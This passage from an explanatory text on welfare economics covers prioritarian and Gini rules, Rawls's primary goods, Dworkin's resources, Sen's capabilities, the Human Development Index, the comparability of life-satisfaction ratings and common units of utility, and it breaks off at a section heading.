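Another reply is that we have no reliable intuitions about units or percentages of welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that prioritarians then have no way to choose how much priority to give the worse off, since Parfit left that choice to such intuitions. Their answer seems right about trade-offs stated only in numbers, but a prioritarian could still appeal to judgements about particular lives.

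Nebel and Stefánsson argue that generalized Gini rules, which give up separability, face even more forceful dilemmas. One danger is that the weights compound from position to position. If a gain of 0.9 to any position outweighs a gain of 1 to the position just above it, each position's weight must be more than 10/9 of the weight on the position above. In a society of 100 people, the worst-off position then counts more than 33,000 times as much as the best-off.

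## Primary goods, resources and capabilities in place of welfare

Every rule so far, however much priority it gives the worse off, ranks options by people's welfare alone. Sen's case of the tax and the motorcyclist's accident showed that options with identical welfare numbers can still differ in ways that seem to matter. In a harsher example, a hungry poor person has a welfare of 40 and a well-fed rich person has 100. Giving the poor person some of the rich person's food would raise the poor person's welfare to 70 and lower the rich person's to 80. Because the poor person is a sadist, letting them torture the rich person would produce the same numbers.

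Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, reply that we condemn torture because of what it does to people's welfare, often for years afterwards. The example assumes that torturing someone can make up for a lack of food, and that losing some food is as bad as being tortured. If the numbers for torture were 71 and 81, anyone who still preferred the transfer of food would be choosing what is worse for both people. The reply makes the example hard to believe, but as with the accident, Sen's objection is still hard to answer if the numbers measure pleasure.

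Rights raise a similar difficulty. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for a woman not to read it. What she reads is her business, so the strength of his second desire doesn't make it more important. Other claims are not about well-being at all. Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that a woman can demand the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, whether or not she would otherwise be worse off than they are.

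Welfare numbers can also be misleading because people's desires adapt to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster, writing in Sen and Williams's collection, discusses a 1949 study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought good prospects had raised the soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead stop wanting promotion, and that better prospects revive the desire. If so, satisfaction falls as opportunities improve, and a ranking by satisfaction favours the service with the worse prospects.

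Blackorby and colleagues would count the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and perhaps autonomous. This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to decide which preferences are autonomous. Elster admits to having no general definition but proposes a partial test. When the available options change, an autonomous preference may fade into indifference but should not reverse. Once we correct people's preferences in this way, we can no longer find out how well off they are just by asking them or watching what they choose.

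Expensive tastes cause the opposite problem. Suppose two people have the same income, but one is content with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Leximin applied to welfare would require transferring money from the first to the second until they were equally satisfied. Many people would deny that the second person has a claim to the money, even if the welfare measurements are accurate.

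### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls, who devised this example, denies it too. In the 1982 paper in Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls compares people by their shares of five kinds of primary goods:

- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation
- the powers that come with positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need to have a sense of their own worth

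People with very different aims in life need primary goods to form, revise and pursue those aims. Rawls thinks that citizens who disagree about what makes a life good will never agree on how to compare their happiness, but can agree on a public list of primary goods.

On this view, society is responsible for giving everyone a fair share of primary goods, and individuals are responsible for adjusting their aims to the share they can expect. People with modest tastes have presumably done this already, and it would be unfair to give them less so that others can avoid adjusting their aims. Rawls argues that the intensity of a desire doesn't show that justice requires us to satisfy it, just as the fervor of a religious belief doesn't show that the belief is true.

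The argument assumes that people can change their tastes, but they cannot change a disability. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. Ana and Ben in our earlier example fit this case, since her welfare is the square root of her income and his is twice the square root of his. The rules lead to very different divisions of £100 between them.

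| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | £20 | £80 |
| Leximin applied to welfare | £80 | £20 |
| Leximin applied to income | £50 | £50 |

If income is the only primary good at stake, Ana's disability makes no difference to her share. Rawls had defended setting such hard cases aside because pity for people distant from us can distort our judgement. Sen answers that leaving these cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. People's needs also vary with their health, climate, work and body size, so the differences are not confined to a few hard cases. In the 1982 paper, Rawls still assumes that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, but accepts that disability may require a broader notion than primary goods.

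### Dworkin's equality of resources

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different standard in 1981, which also holds people responsible for their tastes but compensates them for disabilities. He imagines castaways who divide an island by auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction ends when everything has been sold and nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition Dworkin calls the envy test.

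Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have 100 clamshells each, and the island has 10 bottles of wine and 100 loaves of bread.

| Who wants what | Price of a bottle | Price of a loaf | Ana buys | Ben buys | Cal buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben want only wine, Cal only bread | 20 | 1 | 5 bottles | 5 bottles | 100 loaves |
| Ana wants only wine, Ben and Cal only bread | 10 | 2 | 10 bottles | 50 loaves | 50 loaves |

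Ana gets half as much wine when Ben wants it too, because each bottle she takes is then one that someone else can't have. Her share doesn't depend on how happy the wine makes her. If she needs eight bottles to be as content as Cal is with bread, she has no claim to the three beyond her share. Giving each person a third of everything would also pass the envy test, but it would leave Cal with unwanted wine.

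Inequality returns once people start to work, invest and fall ill. Dworkin accepts inequalities that result from option luck, the outcome of risks people chose to take, but not those that result from brute luck, such as being born blind. Ordinary insurance turns brute luck into option luck, because people can choose how much cover to buy, but nobody can insure against a condition they already have. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover the average person would have bought if nobody knew who had the condition. The state would then collect the premiums as a tax and pay the benefits to people with disabilities (*Freedom, Markets, and Well-being*, Pomona College course notes, 2017).

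Suppose 5 people in 100 are blind and earn £10,000 a year, while the others earn £30,000, and the average person would have bought £12,000 of insurance cover against blindness. Everyone pays a premium of £600, which raises £60,000, enough to pay each blind person £12,000. Sighted people end up with £29,400 and blind people with £21,400.

A later version of the notes, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), raises two objections. Nobody chose this policy, so it is unclear how it turns brute luck into option luck. The average cover may also be too low to meet a disabled person's needs. The second objection is more serious than it looks, because insurance can leave a disabled person with less than an equal share. Suppose people know they have an even chance of being Ana or Ben in the £100 example, and choose the insurance that maximizes their expected welfare. They will choose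 the division with the highest total welfare, which gives Ana £20. If each starts with £50, the insurance takes £30 from Ana, who is disabled, because money does her less good. The economist John Roemer raised a problem of this kind in 1985. A defender of Dworkin could reply that real people would insure against specific needs, such as needing a wheelchair, and that money for a wheelchair is worth most to someone who can't walk. This reply is plausible for many disabilities, but it makes Ana's share depend on how efficiently she turns money into welfare, which equality of resources was supposed to ignore.

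### Sen's capabilities

Leximin applied to welfare gives Ana £80, but Sen objects that her claim to help shouldn't depend on her being unhappy. Suppose she has a cheerful temperament that adds 7 to her welfare at every level of income. With £50 each, she and Ben are now about equally well off, so leximin gives her no more than him. Maximising the sum of welfare still gives her only £20, and she has as many primary goods as Ben. If we still think she should get help, it must be for another reason, which Sen suggests is her inability to move about.

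Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does and is, such as moving about, being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve functionings. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat well. What a person can do with a given amount of goods depends on conversion factors, such as disability, body size and climate. If Ana needs a £30 wheelchair to get about, dividing £100 equally between her and Ben leaves her with £20 for everything else and Ben with £50. Giving her £65 and Ben £35 would enable both to get about and leave each with £35 for everything else.

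Sen argues that the primary goods approach mistakenly treats goods as valuable apart from what they do for people. Welfarism avoids this mistake but considers only people's mental reactions. Capabilities come between the two, because they concern what goods enable people to do. Sen doesn't claim that only capabilities matter, and he accepts that demands such as equal pay for equal work may have a separate basis.

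Sen has also declined to specify which capabilities matter most. Some critics object to this, and it led the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to develop a more definite theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her theory, a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and more of one can't make up for a shortfall in another.

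Blackorby and colleagues think a welfarist can accept much of this. If we can rank all combinations of functionings and capabilities by how good they are for a person, we can treat that ranking as the person's welfare and apply the usual rules. The disagreement is then about what the numbers should measure. It is still about welfarism only where Sen thinks something matters besides how well each person's life goes.

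### Equality of opportunity

Dworkin's distinction between choice and luck can also apply to welfare. In 1989 the philosopher Richard Arneson argued that people should have equal opportunities for welfare. On this view, someone who couldn't help acquiring an expensive taste may have a claim to compensation, but someone who deliberately cultivates a taste for fine wine does not, because they could have been content with less. In *Equality of What?*, Cohen defends "equality of access to advantage", where advantage includes welfare but is broader.

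Roemer made the idea measurable by dividing people into types according to circumstances they can't control, such as their parents' income. He treats differences between types as unfair and attributes differences within a type to effort. To compare effort across types, he uses people's ranks within their own type, since someone from a poor family may have to work harder to reach the same income.

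In an example adapted from *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026), a society has 100 people, each with an income of either 1 or 2.

| Type | Income of 1 | Income of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with rich parents | 2 | 18 |
| 80 people with poor parents | 48 | 32 |

Half the population has each income. A second society has the same overall distribution, but half of each type has each income. The sum, the product and leximin rank the two societies as equally good, because their lists contain the same incomes in a different order. Someone who values equality of opportunity prefers the second.

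Wienand and colleagues derive a formula for how much better it is. If q(s) is type s's share of the population and U(s) is the average utility of its members, social welfare is

V = −(1/θ) ln[Σ q(s) e^(−θU(s))],

where the parameter θ is positive and measures aversion to inequality of opportunity. The axioms include strong Pareto, separability and anonymity, all applied to types, and a principle that making two types' income distributions identical by averaging them does not make things worse. If the ranking must also stay the same when all incomes are rescaled, utility has to be the logarithm of income.

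As with the Atkinson rules, we can convert V into an equally distributed equivalent. With equal opportunity, the equivalent is an income of 1.414 for every value of θ.

| θ | Equivalent income with unequal opportunity |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1.402 |
| 5 | 1.368 |
| Very large | 1.320 |

With logarithmic utility, this amounts to applying an Atkinson rule twice, first with a parameter of 1 to find each type's equivalent income, then with a parameter of 1 + θ to combine the types. Choosing θ therefore again means deciding how much priority to give the worse off, now among groups instead of individuals.

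Although mobility between generations in the United States fell substantially from the cohort born in the 1950s to the one born in the 1960s, Wienand and colleagues find no corresponding fall in social welfare if θ is low but plausible. Few of their comparisons between cohorts or regions hold across even a narrow range of θ.

Blackorby and colleagues doubt that opportunities matter in themselves. They argue that parents try to give their children opportunities because they care about how the children's lives go. The analogy with parents works less well between adults, who may resent having to pay for the results of each other's choices.

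### Combining people's indices

If we replace welfare with another measure, we still have to choose how to combine the numbers. If the numbers in the running example are capability indices instead of welfare levels, the sum, the product and leximin still rank different options first. Sen acknowledges that we could equalise an index of basic capabilities, apply leximin to it or add up people's gains.

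The invariance questions also apply to indices of advantage. Someone with £2,000 doesn't necessarily have twice the advantage of someone with £1,000, even though incomes seem easier to compare than minds. If an index shows only who is more advantaged, we have level comparability and can't add up gains. This is enough for Rawls's difference principle, which only requires identifying the least advantaged. A prioritarian who wants to limit the priority given to the worse off needs an index with a meaningful zero or unit.

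Dworkin's auction avoids comparing one person's advantage with another's, because each person compares the bundles using their own preferences. A division of resources passes the envy test if no one prefers someone else's bundle to their own. But the test only separates divisions that pass from those that fail, so it can't rank two that fail. Most governments have to choose between divisions that fail.

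### The index problem

Before we can combine people's indices, we have to decide how to weight the components. Suppose Ana scores 9 for health and 4 for schooling, while Ben scores 4 for health and 9 for schooling. If health counts twice as much as schooling, their totals are 22 and 17, so leximin gives priority to Ben. If schooling counts twice as much as health, the totals are reversed and Ana has priority. Sen calls this a serious problem for both capabilities and primary goods. Where people's preferences broadly agree, they settle some comparisons, but Sen thinks the rest depend on conventions about relative importance, which differ between cultures. Using each person's own weights instead can conflict with unanimous preference.

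Combining health, schooling and income into one number has the same structure as combining different people's welfare, with dimensions in place of people. It can be harder because the dimensions may be measured on different types of scale. For example, income has a meaningful zero, while a health rating may only rank states from worse to better.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply an impossibility theorem proved by Anna Khmelnitskaya to concepts with several dimensions. Suppose the dimensions fall into at least two groups, each with its own type of scale, and comparisons between groups are not meaningful. If the ranking satisfies weak Pareto, continuity, the three welfarism axioms and the invariance condition that matches these scales, one group determines the whole ranking, and the dimensions outside it don't even break ties.

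Suppose, for example, that there are two dimensions, income and health. Incomes are positive amounts in an arbitrary currency, and only the order of health ratings is meaningful.

1. Suppose doubling someone's income more than makes up for a fall in health from 7 to 5. Since only the order of the ratings matters, it must more than make up for any fall.
2. Now suppose a 10 per cent rise in income doesn't more than make up for some fall in health. By the same reasoning, it doesn't do so for any fall, and because the currency is arbitrary, this is true at every income.
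3. Eight rises of 10 per cent more than double a person's income. If each comes with a slight fall in health, no step is an improvement, so the overall change isn't one either. This contradicts step 1.

The same argument works for a rise of any size, so the slightest gain in income must outweigh any loss of health. If doubling income isn't enough in step 1, we can start from a larger increase that is. If no increase is ever enough, health always takes priority over income.

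One way out is to give up continuity. Rawls does this in part, because he gives the basic liberties priority over the other primary goods, so no economic gain can justify restricting them. That settles conflicts between liberty and income, but not those between income and the social bases of self-respect. Hedden and Nebel call strict priority highly implausible for many concepts. They also doubt that comparing dimensions directly would help, since it seems nonsensical to ask whether a person's knowledge is greater than her pleasure. They prefer to reject the invariance condition, which they think rests on too restrictive a view of measurement.

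### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines health, schooling and income. It treats each as a positive quantity with a fixed zero, so the three can be multiplied, as we saw with the Nash rule. The index converts each figure to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean of the three results. The calculation for India below uses the 2023 figures from the Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*.

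| Dimension | Figures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72.0 years | (72.0 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) | 0.800 |
| Schooling | 13.0 years expected for children, 6.9 years completed by adults | Average of 13.0 ÷ 18 and 6.9 ÷ 15 | 0.591 |
| Income | $9,047 per person | ln(9,047 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) | 0.681 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.800 × 0.591 × 0.681, which is 0.685.

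Raising the upper limit for life expectancy would lower every country's health score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The lower limit matters more, as the zero does for the Nash product, because it affects how much extra income the index treats as equivalent to an extra year of life. At India's level, an extra year of life expectancy raises the health score from 52/65 to 53/65, or by 1.9 per cent, which has the same effect on the index as a 9 per cent rise in income. If the scale for life expectancy started at 0 instead of 20, the extra year would have the same effect as only a 6.5 per cent rise in income.

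The inequality-adjusted version reduces each dimension's score by its Atkinson index with a parameter of 1. If one adult had 4 years of schooling and another had 12, the average would be 8 and the geometric mean 6.9, so the schooling score would fall by 13 per cent. The adjusted index is the geometric mean of the three reduced scores. For India, the adjustment lowers the index by 30.7 per cent, from 0.685 to 0.475.

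The adjusted index takes geometric means both across people and across dimensions, so it can't show whether the same people are deprived in every dimension.

| | Ana's health and schooling | Ben's health and schooling | Geometric mean for each dimension | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second society | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |

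If we first calculate a geometric mean for each person, Ana and Ben both score 0.6 in the first society, but 0.9 and 0.4 in the second. Leximin ranks the first society higher, the sum ranks the second higher, and the product ranks them equally. To use leximin or the sum in this way, the Programme would need data on the health, schooling and income of the same individuals, but its figures for the three dimensions come from different sources.

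## Whether welfare can be compared between people in practice

Nobody can count welfare the way officials count years of schooling. Baccelli points out that whether social choice needs welfare comparisons is a separate question from whether anyone can make them. Robbins doubted that anyone could make them by observation. Researchers have since tried to compare welfare using judgements about whole positions in life, survey ratings, sums of money and shared units of utility.

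### Judging whose position is better

We can ask whether it would be better to be Ana in y, with her tastes and circumstances, or Ben in z, with his. Arrow called this kind of judgement extended sympathy, and economists call a ranking of such positions an extended preference. A judge who can rank every position can compare levels of welfare between people, which is the only kind of comparison leximin requires.

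Harsanyi obtained comparisons of gains too, by letting the judge rank lotteries over positions. Suppose the judge is indifferent between being Ben in y and having an even chance of being Ana in z or Ben in x. The judge then places Ben in y halfway between the other two positions, as 8 is halfway between 4 and 12. Sen's objection to Harsanyi also applies here, because the judge's attitude to risk affects the comparison.

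Judges will probably agree when one position is worse in every respect, but they may disagree about whether a monk's life is better than a dancer's. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough, because differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing, and anyone with the same history would have the same tastes. The philosopher John Broome replied that knowing what causes a preference doesn't make us share it. Two people who understand why the monk loves silence can still disagree about which life is better. In a 2012 book, Adler dealt with disagreement by accepting a comparison only if all suitably informed and rational judges would make it, which leaves some positions unranked.

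Adler and Decancq start from the principle that two people are equally well off if they have the same attributes, such as income and health, and the same preferences. Applying this principle doesn't require a judge. It also lets us compare gains. Suppose Stacey would gain more from one change than from another, and Thom's attributes and preferences before and after a change of his own match what Stacey's would be before and after the smaller change. Then Stacey would gain more from the larger change than Thom gains from his.

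The principle is hard to reject, but it covers only people with the same preferences. Even then we have to decide which preferences count, since two people may rank all outcomes that involve no risk alike but differ in how they feel about risk. For people with different preferences, we need a further rule for matching their scales, because preferences over lotteries don't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale.

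### What life-satisfaction ratings measure

A simpler approach is to ask people how satisfied they are and compare their answers. If everyone used a 0-to-10 scale in the same way, and each step marked the same change in welfare, we could compare both levels and gains in welfare between people. Comparing ratios would also require 0 to mark a meaningful zero of welfare.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers to happiness surveys almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Someone who answers "very happy" may be just above the threshold for that answer or far above it. Ranking two groups without guessing requires, among other things, that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the less happy group gives the highest. In the article's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examine nine well-known findings,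 and none of the comparisons meets all the requirements.

Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show how much depends on this. They stretch the top of the scale by replacing each happiness level h with e^(ch), where a larger c stretches it more. If a group's happiness had an average of μ and a variance of σ², its new average is

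exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so a wider spread now raises the average. Among British men aged 16 to 60, married men have an average of 5.40 and a variance of 4.97, while men who have never married have 5.26 and 5.79. Once c exceeds 0.32, the men who have never married come out happier on average. At that point their happiness is still less skewed than incomes in the United States.

Some comparisons are more fragile than others. In the table, the stretching is mild for unemployment and much stronger for the two countries.

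| Comparison | Bell curve | Top stretched | Bottom stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of inflation that do as much harm as one point of unemployment | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| Nigeria's rank among 59 countries | 5th | 1st | 59th |
| Iraq's rank among 59 countries | 59th | 59th | 51st |

Bond and Lang note that stretching the bottom of the scale is equivalent to using a social welfare function that gives more weight to the least happy. One person might think the unemployed are less happy than their answers suggest, and another might think the welfare of the unemployed matters more. Both could arrive at the same total, so we can't use the survey to determine which of them is right.

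People's later behaviour provides a partial check on whether their satisfaction ratings can be compared. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations of people in Britain, Germany and Australia to compare satisfaction with home, partner, job or health in one year with whether people moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital by the next. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by a narrow margin. The chance of leaving fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose.

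This suggests that people use the numbers consistently. It doesn't show that Ana's 7 means the same as Ben's, because the main analysis compares each person's ratings with that person's own average. The straight line would prove that the steps between ratings represent equal changes in welfare only if the chance of leaving falls evenly as welfare rises.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested more directly whether people treat the steps between ratings as equal. They asked British and American adults to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had understood them when rating their lives. On an index from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale, the 883 people who passed the checks averaged about 0.17. On a scale with only three answers, that average would mean one step was about 1.4 times as large as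 the other.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change sign under plausible assumptions about the distances between survey answers, and about 60 per cent could if any distances that preserve the order of the answers are allowed. The signs for unemployment and income were fairly robust, but the ratio between their effects was not. This ratio measures how much extra income would make up for losing a job, and anyone who adds up gains and losses needs numbers of that kind.

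### Correcting for how people use the scale

Equal steps between ratings would not be enough to make different people's ratings comparable. Wherever the data allow a test, Bond and Lang reject the hypothesis that different groups use the same thresholds for choosing a rating, although the test assumes that underlying happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. Disabled people in Britain seem to choose the highest ratings at lower levels of satisfaction than other people do, so some of their apparent adaptation to disability may be a change in how they answer.

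In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measure differences in how people use rating scales with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 online workers in the United States to rate things like the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100, and to rate described situations, such as often forgetting things. One person's answers are roughly a straight-line function of another's, so two numbers, a shift up or down and a stretch, describe how each person uses the scale.

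Suppose Ben rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, while Ana rates the same circles at 40, 52 and 64. Her ratings equal 32 plus 0.4 times his. If she rates her life at 60 and he rates his at 65, her rating corresponds to 70 on his scale, so she is more satisfied than he is. Each of her points equals 2.5 of his. If the welfare numbers in the running example were ratings of this kind, moving from x to y would give Ana 2 points, equal to 5 on Ben's scale, and Ben would lose 4. The sum on his scale would then be higher in y than in x.

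In the survey, the correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with people's characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. It had the largest effect on measured inequality. Removing both random error and differences in scale use cut the variance of well-being between people by more than half. An inequality-averse rule may therefore respond partly to differences in how people fill in surveys.

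The correction works better for groups than for individuals, because a few calibration questions give only a noisy estimate of one person's shift and stretch. It also assumes that people rate their lives the way they rate circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all their questions, so a general correction misses the rest. Questions about described lives are closer than circles to what people rate when they rate their own lives, but the economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that people may imagine the same description differently.

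Some people also give only round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, and a shift and a stretch can't capture this habit. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that it varies with education and, to a lesser extent, income, and that it has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income on life satisfaction.

### Measuring gains in money

Economists often measure a gain by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get it. They can estimate this from people's choices, and add the amounts because they are all in pounds. But a pound may be worth more to one person than to another.

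Suppose again that welfare is the square root of income, and that Ana earns £10,000 and Ben £40,000. An improvement that adds 1 to welfare is worth up to £199 to Ana, since paying that much would lower her welfare from 100 to 99, and up to £399 to Ben. A project that adds 1.5 to Ana's welfare is worth about £298 to her, so a planner who goes by total willingness to pay would choose the smaller welfare gain for Ben instead. The weights in the Green Book are an attempt to correct for this.

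Money-metric utility also expresses levels of well-being in money, as the amount a person would need, at a fixed set of reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. It ranks each person's options as that person does, but comparisons between people depend on the reference prices. In an example discussed below, two households each have an income of 1, and two goods each cost 1. One household spends 20 per cent of its income on good 1 and the other spends 50 per cent. If current prices are used as the reference, their money-metric utilities are equal. If the reference price of good 1 is 2, the figures are 1.11 and 1.33, although neither household's life has changed. The second figure is higher because that household relies more on good 1 and would need more money to make up for the higher price. Equivalent income extends the idea to things like health, and it too requires a choice of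 reference point.

### Finding a common unit

In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities seemed to require some "outside thing" that both could measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, suggest that a transfer can be this outside thing. By their definition, people's gains are comparable if one transfer raises everyone's utility by the same amount.

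In their simplest example, person s gets utility

uₛ = x₁ + vₛ(x₂)

from x₁ units of good 1 and x₂ units of good 2. People may value good 2 very differently, but t extra units of good 1 always add t to anyone's utility. We can therefore measure every other gain by the amount of good 1 that would be just as welcome. This gives unit comparability but not level comparability.

The transfer can involve more than one good. For example, it could multiply everything a person has by e^t. The main requirements are that transfers of t and then t′ have the same effect as one transfer of t + t′, and that a transfer of t adds t to a person's utility, whoever they are and whatever they start with. If two people have the same preferences, their utilities can then differ only by a constant, so they gain equally from the same change.

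Sometimes no common unit exists for measuring people's welfare. For example, if three people divide a fixed cake and each wants only a larger share, no transfer makes all of them better off.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, where a common unit exists, a planner must add up utilities if the planner satisfies binary independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and uses no information beyond unit comparability. Their proof closely follows the one by d'Aspremont and Gevers, but they define the common unit instead of assuming it. Neither theorem gives an egalitarian an independent reason to accept the sum.

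The choice of unit also matters. Suppose everyone faces the same lottery over sums of money, prefers more money to less and follows expected utility theory. Different transfers of probability then lead to three familiar rules.

| Transfer that defines the unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Move a fixed amount of probability between prizes in a way that everyone welcomes | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
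| Move it from the worst prize to the best | Relative utilitarianism |
| Raise the chances of all prizes except the worst by the same proportion | Nash product |

The last transfer multiplies everyone's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, by the same factor. It therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's expected utility, and the sum of these logarithms ranks lotteries in the same order as the Nash product. If people's preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures of them are the only ones available.

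Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100. On a scale from 0 to 1, £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. Moving one percentage point of probability from £0 to £100 raises both expected utilities by 0.01. Moving it from £0 to £50 raises Ana's by 0.008 and Ben's by 0.004, so if we use that transfer as the unit of welfare for both, Ben's utility on the original scale counts twice as much as Ana's. Their preferences don't determine which transfer we should use.

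In a tax example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of that income on good 1 and the rest on good 2. Both goods cost 1, and a tax on either would raise the same revenue. Caradonna and Raines compare money-metric utility, at reference prices of 2 and 1, with a common unit based on scaling all of a household's consumption by the same proportion. The bottom row adds another common unit that also fits these households' preferences.

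| Measure of welfare | Total loss from taxing good 1 | Total loss from taxing good 2 | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit based on proportional changes in consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 | Good 1 |
| Money-metric utility | 1.55 | 1.31 | Good 2 |
| Unit based on the square root of good 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | Good 2 |

Under the money measure, a given percentage loss counts three times as much for the richest household as for the household that spends least on good 1. The richest household buys a lot of good 1, so taxing good 2 looks better. Caradonna and Raines call the sum of these money-metric utilities incoherent, because no common unit can produce them.

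But the bottom row has a common unit and favours the same tax. We can represent the households' preferences by √x₂ + k√x₁, with k equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. Adding t to the square root of each household's amount of good 2 adds t to every household's utility. The example therefore shows that money measures can fail the test for a common unit, but it doesn't show which tax is better. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical reasons, and they don't claim that their utilities reflect what people feel.

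### What evidence would help

People who have lived in both positions, for example before and after becoming disabled, could provide evidence about welfare levels. If people with different tastes agreed about which position was better, and calibrated ratings supported their judgment, we would have good grounds for the comparison. If they still disagreed when fully informed, a single ranking of positions would have to override some people's judgments.

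We can also test corrected ratings. Benjamin and colleagues found that their correction strengthened the link between how tall people rate themselves and their height in objective units. Welfare has no objective units, but behaviour provides a weaker check. If a correction works, people with the same corrected job satisfaction should be about equally likely to quit when quitting is equally hard for them. Deaton has also suggested testing whether people rate their own life the same as a description that matches it.

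Choices alone can't determine a common unit of welfare, because different units may fit the same preferences. To decide between the units in the tax example, we would need evidence other than choices about whether losing a tenth of its consumption is equally bad for a rich household and a poor one. Calibrated ratings could provide some, but these depend on how the scale is spaced, and the ratios a planner needs are the least robust results in the survey literature.

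No test could detect the hidden difference between minds that Jevons imagined, so we can rule it out only by assuming that people who are alike in every relevant respect are equally well off. This assumption seems reasonable, because rejecting it means believing in an undetectable difference. It best supports comparisons between people with similar tastes and circumstances, and offers less support as their tastes diverge.

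## Whether limits of measurement rule out an ethical ranking

Even perfect evidence about people's welfare would not give us a natural unit for it. Length has no natural unit either, since we can record it in metres or in feet and neither is the correct unit. In many theorems about social welfare, the ethical conclusions depend on this kind of arbitrariness. The inference from arbitrary units to an ethical conclusion has four steps.

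1. No unit of welfare is the correct one.
2. The ranking of options must therefore not depend on the unit.
3. Halving the unit doubles every welfare number.
4. So doubling every welfare number must not change the ranking.

A parallel argument about the zero point concludes that adding 10 to every number must not change the ranking either.

Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) explains the appeal of this inference before rejecting it. Suppose we can measure welfare in utils or in shmutils, and one util equals two shmutils. If a rule picks x when we use utils and y when we use shmutils, we have to discover the right unit before we can choose. That would be like agreeing to run a distance in miles but refusing to run it in kilometres. Matthew Adler, who accepts the inference, points out that both measures contain the same information about levels, differences and ratios, and asks what further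 information about welfare there could be.

### What the inference excludes

*Prioritarianism* (Adler and Holtug 2019) defines the priority view by axioms that don't mention units. Adler adds the doubling requirement, which leaves only the Atkinson rules, and these don't work when welfare is negative.

No other prioritarian rule can replace them. Suppose four people, including Ana and Ben, are at zero, and giving Ana 1 while taking 0.5 from Ben is exactly as good as leaving everyone at zero, so that (1, −0.5, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 0, 0). Continuity guarantees that some loss to Ben balances Ana's gain, and the same argument works for other amounts.

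1. If doubling makes no difference, (2, −1, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Moving 1 from the first person to the third, and 0.5 from the fourth to the second, gives (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5). Both transfers go from a better-off to a worse-off person, so this list is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. But the list contains the original balanced change twice, once for the first two people and once for the last two. By separability and anonymity, it ties with (0, 0, 0, 0).

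Adler has mentioned a way to keep all the numbers positive, which is to put zero at the lowest welfare anyone has in any available option. Nebel shows that adding an option that is worse for everyone can then reverse the choice between two others. Suppose we rank options by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, and have to choose between (1, 1) and (0, 3). The first is better, by 2 to 1.73. Now we add a third option, which would put both people at −100 on the original scale. The zero moves down by 100, so the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the second is now better, by 20.15 to 20.10.

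### New units and real changes

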